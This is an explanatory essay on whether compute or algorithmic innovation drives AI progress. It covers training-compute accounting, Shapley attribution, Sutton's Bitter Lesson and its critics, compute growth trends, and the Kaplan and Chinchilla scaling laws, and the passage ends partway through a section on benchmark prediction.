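# Does compute scaling or algorithmic innovation drive AI progress, and what follows if it is compute?

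## What it means to say that compute drives AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve when developers train them with more computation ("compute"), better methods or better data. Developers have done all three together since the early 2010s, and researchers disagree about how much of the improvement each one explains. Compute attracts most of the attention because it is the easiest to count, buy and restrict. The phrase "compute drives AI progress" has at least four meanings, so two people can disagree about it when each is correct about a different meaning.

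### Training a model and counting the work

Most of the dispute is about language models. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such a model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pre-training. The developer cuts a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The average error is called the loss. In post-training, developers then train the model further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which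 rewards the outputs they want and penalises the rest. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a network design from 2017.

All of this is arithmetic on a very large scale. The unit for counting it is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. Training compute is a total.)

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the reasoning behind a rule that lets anyone estimate the total from two numbers. Passing one token through a network with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP, because each parameter multiplies one number and the program adds the result to a running sum. Working backwards through the network, to find out how each weight should change, takes about twice as much again, or 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens

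C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute.

The largest Transformers in that study had 1.5 billion parameters. The default training run had 250,000 steps of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 131 billion tokens in total. Training a model of that size for that long therefore takes 6 × 1.5 billion × 131 billion, or roughly 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A machine that performed 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about two weeks. The rule leaves out some of the work of relating each token to its context, which would add around 5 per cent for a model of this size. D also counts repeated tokens. The text collection held only about 23 billion tokens, so a run of this length goes through it nearly six times.

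The compute figure C already includes the amount of data, since doubling the training tokens for a given model doubles C. When researchers list "data" as a cause of progress separate from compute, they mostly mean what the text contains and how well it was selected. Under the rule, a developer can also use the same C to train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot, and knowing how to divide compute between model size and text is part of method.

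Training compute is the compute developers use to train one finished model, including reinforcement learning. They use research compute for the experiments that come before that training, and a trained model uses test-time compute while it works on a task.

### A common unit for methods and hardware

To compare the benefit of a new method with that of more compute, researchers need to measure both in the same unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sets out one way to do this. Researchers train one model with compute C and without the new method, then another with the same C and the new method, which scores higher. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to reach the higher score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain, so if the old method would have needed five times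 the compute, the gain is 5. Each model has to make the best use of its compute, because a badly trained baseline would inflate the result.

A compute-equivalent gain of 5 applies to a particular test and a particular family of models. Davidson and colleagues warn that many improvements help in only one domain, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, while extra training compute tends to help across domains. Two methods with the same gain may therefore differ greatly in general usefulness.

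The gain can also vary with the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. For some innovations f is flat. For others it rises, so a method might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2 in a small run and by a factor of 20 in a large one. Innovations whose gain rises with compute are called scale-dependent, and they complicate almost every measurement in this field.

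Algorithmic progress is the decline over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of that requirement, so efficiency doubles when the requirement halves. In a newsletter essay, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, prefers the term "software progress" because better data also lowers the requirement and may account for much of the decline.

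Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose a new model is trained with ten times the compute of an older one, using methods three times as efficient. It has thirty times the effective compute, so it should perform about as well as a model trained with the old methods on thirty times the older model's compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) builds the same quantity from the parameter and token counts in the 6ND rule. If better methods make each parameter as useful as one and a half were before, and each token as useful as two, effective compute triples even though the machines do no more arithmetic.

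Multiplying efficiency by compute is valid only if the two affect capability solely through their product, an assumption that Cunningham and colleagues state and then qualify. Innovations whose gains depend on scale violate it. Suppose a developer adopts the method whose gain rises from 2 to 20, and afterwards only enlarges its training runs. Without any further invention, the developer's efficiency improves tenfold relative to the method it replaced, but not at all relative to the developer's own first model. Gundlach and colleagues make the general point that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method the researcher picks as the reference, so a fast rate against an old reference does not imply similar progress relative to today's models.

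### The best score and the price of an old one

Researchers ask two questions about improvement. The first is what raised the best score at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. The second is how little compute later models need to reach a fixed score. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) addressed the second question for image recognition by measuring the compute that later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012.

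Buying more machines raises the best score, but it cannot lower the number of FLOP needed to reach a fixed score. Only better methods and data can do that, so the decline in FLOP needed for old capabilities is not evidence that compute matters little at the frontier.

Distillation shows that making a known level of capability cheaper to reach is different from advancing the best capabilities. A developer who distils a model trains it on the outputs of a stronger one, and the smaller model can then reach a known level of capability at much lower cost. Bengio and colleagues note that this cannot directly advance the best capabilities, because the stronger model has to exist first. Epoch AI applies the same point to effective compute. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets a smaller run come close to matching it but does not help another run of 10²⁵ FLOP surpass it. The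 usual accounting also makes the smaller model look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model.

Scale-dependent innovations make the answers differ in the opposite direction. A method that helps only in very large training runs can improve the best models without reducing the compute needed to match a modest older score.

### Four claims in one phrase

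The accounting claim is about the past. It holds that of the gain in measured performance between two dates, compute explains the larger part.

The counterfactual claim is that progress would slow if compute stopped growing. This is what a forecaster or a regulator usually wants to know, and the accounting claim does not imply it. If compute stopped growing, developers who had been getting most of their gains from it might put more people to work on methods and progress almost as fast. Or they might find that the methods had only been working because compute was growing. Historical data are a weak guide here because, as Epoch AI points out, we can't tell from them what OpenAI would have got in 2023 by training GPT-4 with ten times the compute and the techniques of the time.

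The dependence claim is that algorithmic innovation itself requires compute. One reason is that researchers test ideas by training models, and an idea that looks good in a small model may fail in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues include experimental compute among the inputs to algorithmic improvement and treat a shortage of it as a possible bottleneck. The other reason is that the benefits of some innovations depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute could keep researchers from noticing these innovations, as well as from benefiting from them. To the extent that the dependence claim is true, a table that lists compute and algorithms as separate causes understates the role of compute, because some of the progress listed under "algorithms" required compute.

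The selection claim is that, over decades, methods that can exploit growing compute win out over methods that rely on knowledge people have built in by hand. Someone can accept this and still think that new methods produced most of the gain in a given year, because the claim is about which innovations last, and the winning methods are innovations too.

### Dividing a gain that two inputs made together

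Even the accounting claim, the most modest of these, is hard to apply when the inputs multiply each other. In the example of ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient, we can take logarithms to turn the product into a sum. Compute then accounts for about two-thirds of the thirtyfold increase in effective compute (log 10 ÷ log 30 ≈ 0.68). The same split applies to the score only if each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points and the new methods are worth the same at every scale.

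Suppose they are not. Compared with an old model, more compute alone adds 10 points to a test score, better algorithms alone add 2, and the two together add 40. How much of the 40 belongs to compute? If compute arrives first, it adds 10 and the algorithms add the remaining 30. If the algorithms arrive first, they add 2 and compute adds 38. Neither order has a better claim than the other, so one can average them:

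| Order | Points from compute | Points from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 10 | 30 |
| Algorithms first | 38 | 2 |
| Average | 24 | 16 |

The average is called the Shapley value. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides winnings among players who earn more together than apart. With three inputs, the average is over six orders. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used it in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* because their formula for performance was nonlinear, so they could not read each input's share off the coefficients. Ho and colleagues adopted the technique for language models.

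The Shapley value is attractive because the parts always add up to the whole, but it relies on a convention for dividing joint gains. In the example, 28 of the 40 points appear only when both inputs are present, and the Shapley value assigns 14 to each. That is a reasonable way to divide credit, but a poor way to predict what happens when one input is removed. Without the extra compute, the gain drops from 40 points to 2, a loss of 95 per cent. Without the better algorithms, it drops to 10, a loss of 75 per cent. Neither loss can be calculated from compute's Shapley share, which is 60 per cent.

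The shares also depend on the choice of score. Ho and colleagues divide up reductions in perplexity, which rises exponentially with loss, and dividing up reductions in loss would generally give different shares for the same models. They also predicted the marginal contributions from a fitted formula, rather than retraining each old design with a modern budget and measuring its score.

### What the leftover contains

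Economists face a similar problem in growth accounting. They measure how much an economy's output grew, subtract the growth that extra capital and labour would explain, and attribute the rest to productivity. Because they calculate this residual instead of observing it directly, it includes the effects of any inputs they omitted or measured badly, as well as real improvements in technique.

Estimates of algorithmic progress from historical records have the same character. Ho and colleagues let effective parameters and effective data grow at a constant rate with the calendar year, so the date stands in for everything that changed over time, including better architectures and better training text. They say they cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better use of the same data. They also mention that researchers may have gradually adopted more favourable ways of running the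 tests, although they doubt that this could explain gains as large as they estimate.

Errors in the compute figures carry over into the residual. Suppose effective compute rose thirtyfold between two models and the records show a tenfold rise in training compute. The residual is then 3. If the developer used twenty times the compute without disclosing it, the true efficiency gain is 1.5, and unreported compute accounts for the remaining factor of two. Developers also tended to adopt new methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects statistically.

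A controlled experiment, in which a researcher changes one method and holds data and compute fixed, has far less room for such a leftover. But these experiments are expensive at large scale and cover only the innovations that researchers thought to include.

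## The historical argument and the record of compute growth

Most discussion of the selection claim goes back to Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation are the most effective, "and by a large margin". He helped to found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. His evidence comes from four fields.

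Most chess researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, but Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on deep search, using special hardware to examine enormous numbers of possible continuations. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, with programs that played against themselves to learn a value function, an estimate of how good a position is. In a US government speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical methods based on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states and needed much more computation. According to Sutton, the statistical methods won. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features have replaced programs that researchers wrote to find edges or simple solid shapes.

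Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan a project as if they will always have the computer they have now. On a fixed computer, the surest way to improve a program is to add knowledge of the subject. Suppose this hand-coded knowledge makes a program as good as a general method that uses eight times the compute. If the price of computation halves every two years, then after six years the general method can use eight times the compute for the same money, and it keeps improving after that. The hand-coded program gets more compute too, but Sutton thinks built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and leave it less able to benefit from the increase.

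This version of the selection claim still gives algorithms a role. Sutton expects two families of methods, search and learning, to keep scaling. He writes that progress came when computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", and that means was an algorithm. He doesn't estimate how much of the improvement in chess or speech came from faster machines rather than better search or statistics, so the essay cannot settle the accounting claim.

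### Four cases as evidence

Sutton chose his cases knowing how each contest had ended. A fairer test would list the compute-heavy projects under way in, say, 1980 and count how many succeeded. He offers no such count, and without the failures it is hard to judge how often relying on computation worked. In rough notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen also points to problems outside the four fields. Programmers still write operating systems by hand, and human insight has done far more to improve the factoring of large whole numbers than Moore's Law, the long trend of chips doubling in density about every two years. Nielsen thinks that excluding such problems from AI would define AI as whatever hand-written methods have trouble with.

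Some of the evidence is more systematic. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of twenty years of papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. But conferences mostly accept papers about methods that worked, so the failures are probably missing here too. The article also cites an experimental comparison in reinforcement learning, in which general techniques for stabilising training did significantly better than improvements designed specifically for that field. This is closer to a real test of whether general methods win, but it isn't evidence for extra compute, since the stabilising techniques are themselves algorithms.

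The winning programs in Sutton's own examples relied on invention as well as compute. Deep Blue could evaluate about 200 million positions per second, but Nielsen notes that it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for a file blocked by a pawn if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers considered this rule critical in the second game against Kasparov. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, which supports Sutton, but Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Sutton does not specify how long "ultimately" is, so a researcher cannot tell from his argument whether to wait five years or fifty.

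Beren Millidge makes a more general objection in *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020). He argues that most advances came from new structures that could use more compute, and that compute achieved little without them. In his view, no amount of compute available at the time would have let a plain 1990s-style network classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Basic recurrent networks, which process text one token after another, also do far worse than Transformers, even with substantially more compute and data. If Millidge is right, these are real cases of gains that require both compute and algorithmic innovation.

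People disagree about what drove progress in protein folding. The blog post *The bitter lesson six years on* treats AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a victory of compute and scale over forty years of hand-coded biophysics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen quotes, credits the progress to combining machine learning with knowledge of the domain, such as its symmetries.

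### Brooks's reply

Within a week of Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published six objections in *A Better Lesson*. Three of them concern the human ingenuity that deep learning still requires. Convolutional networks, deep learning's best-known success in vision, apply the same small filter at every position in an image. People designed them that way because an object stays the same wherever it appears in the frame, and Brooks thinks that making a network learn this from scratch would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Networks make odd mistakes when designers leave such knowledge out. One mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a speed limit sign, which people don't do because they know that stop signs are red. In his view, collecting and labelling enough images to teach the network about colour would only move the human work somewhere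 else, as does designing a suitable network for each new problem.

Brooks's other objections concern the resources that neural networks need. People learn from a handful of examples, while networks may need billions, and only very large companies can pay for the computation. Moore's Law was slowing, and the computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Chip designers were responding with special-purpose hardware, which takes more human analysis and ties the chip to one kind of network. Brooks concluded that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

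The first group of objections weakens Sutton's argument less than it seems to. He had already written that modern vision networks keep "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", so he and Brooks agree that some structure stays in. They disagree about whether a structure that suits nearly all images counts as built-in human knowledge. A commenter under Brooks's post thought both were right and suggested encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones. Kat Bailey, in *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), traced the disagreement to a difference in aims. Many chess researchers had wanted to understand intelligence and had taken winning at chess as a sign of it, so a machine that won by search met their measure without achieving their goal.

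### Language models and the "age of research"

Many people have cited *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build ever larger language models. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton about this in the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether the models are an example of his lesson. "They are clearly a way of using massive computation," he said, but "they're also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which he said "will be another instance of the bitter lesson".

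Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton answered that starting with human knowledge could work in principle but had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because people get locked into their approach. This answer relies on the same historical cases and makes the lesson hard to refute. If language models keep improving, that can count as a success for massive computation, and if something replaces them, Sutton can count that as a defeat for human knowledge. He claims less for the lesson than many of his readers do. He told Patel, "That's an empirical observation about a particular period in history," and said it need not hold for the next seventy years.

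Anna Rogers distinguishes two readings of Sutton in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The soft reading is that methods that rely on computation have historically beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. The hard reading is that scale is all you need. She thinks language models don't fit even the soft reading, because people have to write the good text these models need, and larger models need more of it. A chess or Go program, by contrast, can generate unlimited games by playing itself.

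Two months after Sutton's interview, Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take some years. He said companies saw scaling as a low-risk investment because adding compute and data to a known recipe would reliably produce a better model. But text for pre-training is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concludes that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

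In support, Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet's developers used two graphics processors (GPUs), and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel countered that the Transformer became the standard only after others had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. He also accepted that much more compute helps to build the very best system. The Decoder (2025) reported that he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. His prediction is about how far the present recipe can go, so compute could still have produced most of the gains so far. Sutskever has a stake in the matter because he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company with far less money for computers than its largest rivals.

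### How fast training compute has grown

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the first widely known measurement of compute growth, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an increase of about 11-fold a year. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained through self-play, training compute rose by a factor of 300,000. Doubling every two years, as under Moore's Law, would have produced a 7-fold increase.

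That pace did not last. Within two months, Ryan Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that it would soon become unaffordable, and GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Part of the apparent slowdown comes from which systems are counted. The AlphaGo programs spent most of their compute on simulated games, and Epoch AI leaves two of them out of its trend because they make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. But growth did slow, and Epoch AI tentatively suggests that this was because developers could at first expand small GPU clusters quickly, while runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

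Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* currently reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing roughly 10,000-fold over the period. This doesn't fit well with Sutskever's labels, because training compute grew faster in much of his age of research than in his age of scaling. His two ages are better understood as describing what researchers spent their time on.

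### Spending, hardware and training time

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated the trend in each for large training runs since 2018. Total compute in this series, which is different from the one behind the 5× figure, grew by 4.17× a year.

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth (logarithmic) |
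|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about two-fifths |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about a third |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | just over a quarter |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6× rather than 4.17×, because Epoch AI doesn't have all three figures for every model. For the models that have all three, the combined trend is 4.27×. Developers may also have kept their chips busier, but Epoch AI had data on this for only 22 models and left it out. For language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates slightly slower growth in training time, at 1.4× a year.

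The same growth can be divided between higher spending and cheaper computation. Epoch AI currently estimates that the cost of frontier training runs rises by 3.5× a year and that, since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year. Multiplying the two gives growth of 5.2× a year, close to the observed 5×. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computation for the rest. This split is rough because the two estimates cover different years. With another of Epoch AI's estimates for hardware, 1.35× a year, the share from cheaper computation falls to about a fifth.

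The price of computation has fallen, as Sutton's argument assumes, but most of the recent growth in compute happened because companies decided to spend more. The higher budgets make his mechanism work faster. When compute grows 5× a year, an advantage equivalent to eight times the compute lasts about fifteen months instead of six years. The higher budgets also make the mechanism depend on investors. Brooks was right that training the largest models would become too expensive for universities, but he was too pessimistic about chips. He cited computer architects who saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year towards twenty, but the speed of the chips in large training runs has grown 1.41× a year, doubling about every two years.

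### Compute and capability rose together

Since AlexNet, developers of the most capable systems have used more and more compute, and their systems have improved enormously. Epoch AI concludes on its dashboard that "the story is dominated by scale". But methods and data improved over the same years, so the record would look similar if they had caused much of the progress. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the Transformer surpassed seq2seq, a translation model from three years earlier, with 61 times less training compute, and that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero one year later with 8 times less.

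Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a recent example of how hard it is to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Since OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Either the new method or additional compute could explain the difference. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which, as Sutskever told Patel, "can actually consume quite a bit of compute", and the long answers use more test-time compute too. We cannot determine from the dates alone whether the method would have achieved much on the budgets of 2020, or whether the extra compute would have achieved much without the method.

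## Controlled experiments that vary compute

In an experiment, unlike in the historical record, researchers can vary compute while keeping the method the same. They train many models that differ in size and amount of training text, measure each model's loss, and fit a curve to the results. If loss falls smoothly as compute rises, the added compute was enough to produce the fall, since nothing else changed. Researchers call the formula for this curve a scaling law. Developers extrapolate from it to plan larger training runs that are too expensive to do more than once.

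Kaplan and colleagues varied model size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and training text from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss followed a power law in each input as long as the others were plentiful, so each doubling of an input cut the loss by a fixed percentage. The fitted exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute split optimally between the two. Doubling model size therefore cut the loss by about 5 per cent, and ten times the compute cut it by about 11 per cent. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude.

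The layout of the network mattered much less. A Transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is good evidence that scale outweighs one class of modest design choices within a single architecture, but we can learn little from it about the value of inventing the Transformer.

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between model size and training text. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger but train it on less than twice as much text. Developers roughly followed this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion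 tokens.

### Chinchilla

Two years later, DeepMind researchers reached a different answer. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division of compute between model size and training text in three ways. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes within each, giving larger models less text. For each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest had seen too little text. Across the nine budgets, this best size grew as C^0.49, where C is compute, and the best number of tokens grew as C^0.51. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46 for model size. These estimates imply that a developer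 with ten times the compute should use a model about three times as large and about three times as much text.

Gopher had used 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. According to the new law, the best model for that much compute would be about a quarter of the size and trained on about four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0, and it did worse in only four subjects. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because they also changed the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and slightly altered the mix of text. They also had only these two runs at large scale. But the advantage was wide, and they had predicted its direction before training the model.

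Chinchilla used no more compute than Gopher, so its gains came from dividing that compute better between model size and training data. An experiment designed to measure the effect of scale had produced algorithmic progress, and other developers soon adopted the new proportions.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had affected Kaplan and colleagues' results. The learning rate sets how far each weight moves in response to an error, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs ended before the rate had come down.

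Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this and other explanations with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the older result, then corrected its set-up one step at a time. On one of their two text collections, the exponent for the best model size changed as follows.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
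| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

(The starting figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had applied a correction for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates. Their uncorrected exponent was 0.88.)

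The decay schedule turned out to matter little. The warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate climbs from zero, distorted the results more. Kaplan and colleagues set it to about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the best training run for a small model. Small models therefore had to be trained on extra text to get past the warm-up, which made the best amount of text for a small budget look larger than it was. This distortion faded as budgets grew, so nearly all the extra compute appeared to belong in larger models.

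Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts, which left out the embedding parameters that convert tokens into numbers the network can process. These are a negligible part of a large model, but by Pearce and Song's figures they make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters. When they left the embeddings out of the Chinchilla formula and restricted it to the model sizes in the older study, they recovered exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. The two explanations overlap, since leaving out the last layer and leaving out the embeddings both distort the figures most for small models.

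In a later study, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimated scaling laws from models of only 4 to 34 million parameters. The accuracy of the laws depended on how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size, while the way of counting parameters made little difference to the fitted loss. They found no visible law with 4 combinations, a rough one with 64 and an accurate one with 256. Small models need more tuning because fewer settings suit them. About 8 per cent of randomly chosen settings brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best loss, compared with 28 per cent for one with 134 million.

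Given this history, we should be careful with the phrase "hold the method fixed", which can mean using the same settings for every model or the best settings for each. Using the same settings throughout hurts small models most, which makes the curve too steep and overstates the effect of compute. Porian and colleagues found this pattern when they shortened the warm-up and retuned, which lowered the loss considerably in small runs but only marginally in large ones. The curve can look smooth despite this mistake, since their reproduction of the older, misleading law followed a straight line almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999.

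### What ten times the compute does to loss

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on limited text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow, and A and B set how large they start.

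The published values for the five constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the position and colour of each dot in a published graph, and found that the formula did not fit them well. It also recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had given Chinchilla 20. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. (Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made things worse.) With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the formula is

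L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, as the other two methods had.

To see how loss depends on compute, we choose the N and D that minimize L for each compute budget C, subject to 6ND = C. The two shrinking terms, whose sum is the reducible loss, then each fall in proportion to C^−0.178, where 0.178 = αβ/(α + β).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
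|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.26 billion | 6.4 billion | 1.11 | 2.93 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.85 billion | 20 billion | 0.74 | 2.55 |
| 10²¹ | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 0.49 | 2.31 |

All three budgets lie within the range of the experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. This regularity makes scaling attractive to developers, but the absolute gains shrink. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.37 and the second by 0.25. The second requires ten times as much additional compute, so it lowers the loss by about one-fifteenth as much per extra FLOP. Halving the reducible loss requires about 49 times as much compute, which would take almost two and a half years at the recent growth rate of five times a year.

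Because the loss is on a logarithmic scale, a loss of 2.93 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 18.7 equally likely tokens. That number falls to 12.9 after the first tenfold rise and to 10.0 after the second, with a floor of 6.2.

(The exponent of 0.178 looks much larger than the 0.050 of Kaplan and colleagues. Much of the difference arises because their formula has no floor and describes the total loss, which falls more slowly than its reducible part.)

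### How far the curve reaches

The estimates quickly become less reliable outside the tested range. At 10²¹ FLOP, the original and re-estimated constants give losses that differ by only 0.01. At 10²⁵ FLOP, they give 1.84 and 1.91. Under the re-estimated formula, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.05, so two fits to much the same experiments differ by more than the benefit of that tenfold increase in compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of a small error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the tested runs, that uncertainty about the loss floor adds to it, and that a change in the data or training procedure can alter the curve itself.

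Some tests of extrapolation have gone very well. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models of particle collisions, then trained five larger ones with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Every prediction was accurate to within 1 per cent. Results on text are more mixed. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a formula fitted to language models of 14 and 30 million parameters predicted the loss of models up to twenty times larger with a typical error of about 8 per cent. The paper presents this as a success, and the test was hard because some of those models had seen the same text dozens of times. But in the worked example, a tenfold increase in compute, from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, lowers the total loss by only about 10 per cent, so an error of 8 per cent could hide most of the benefit.

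The form of the equation is also open to question. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative in which model size and data interact. On one large set of runs, the alternative roughly halved the error for models within the fitted range but barely reduced it for the models furthest outside that range. For both formulas, the error on those furthest models was several times as large as the error within the range.

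### From loss to benchmark scores

People value a lower loss for the abilities that come with it, such as answering questions or writing working programs, but loss predicts these abilities less reliably than compute predicts loss.

One reason is how tests are scored. The loss depends on the probability a model gives to the correct continuation, while a multiple-choice score depends on whether the model ranks the correct option above the wrong ones. A model can therefore give the right answer more probability and still pick a wrong one. Its score can also rise suddenly after a long period without visible progress, when the right answer becomes more probable than the wrong options.

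*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores rose smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the other tasks, scores were noisy, showed no trend, changed direction, got worse or jumped suddenly. Results also depended on the set-up. On the CommonsenseQA test, one research group's models improved smoothly while another group's went up and down, even though both groups had trained on the same collection of web text. Some of the failures may come from the experiments rather than the tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models had losses too similar to show a trend, but a trend appeared in the other group's models, which had a wider range of losses.

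Researchers at Apple got much better predictions by leaving loss out altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the share of correct answers Q directly to compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

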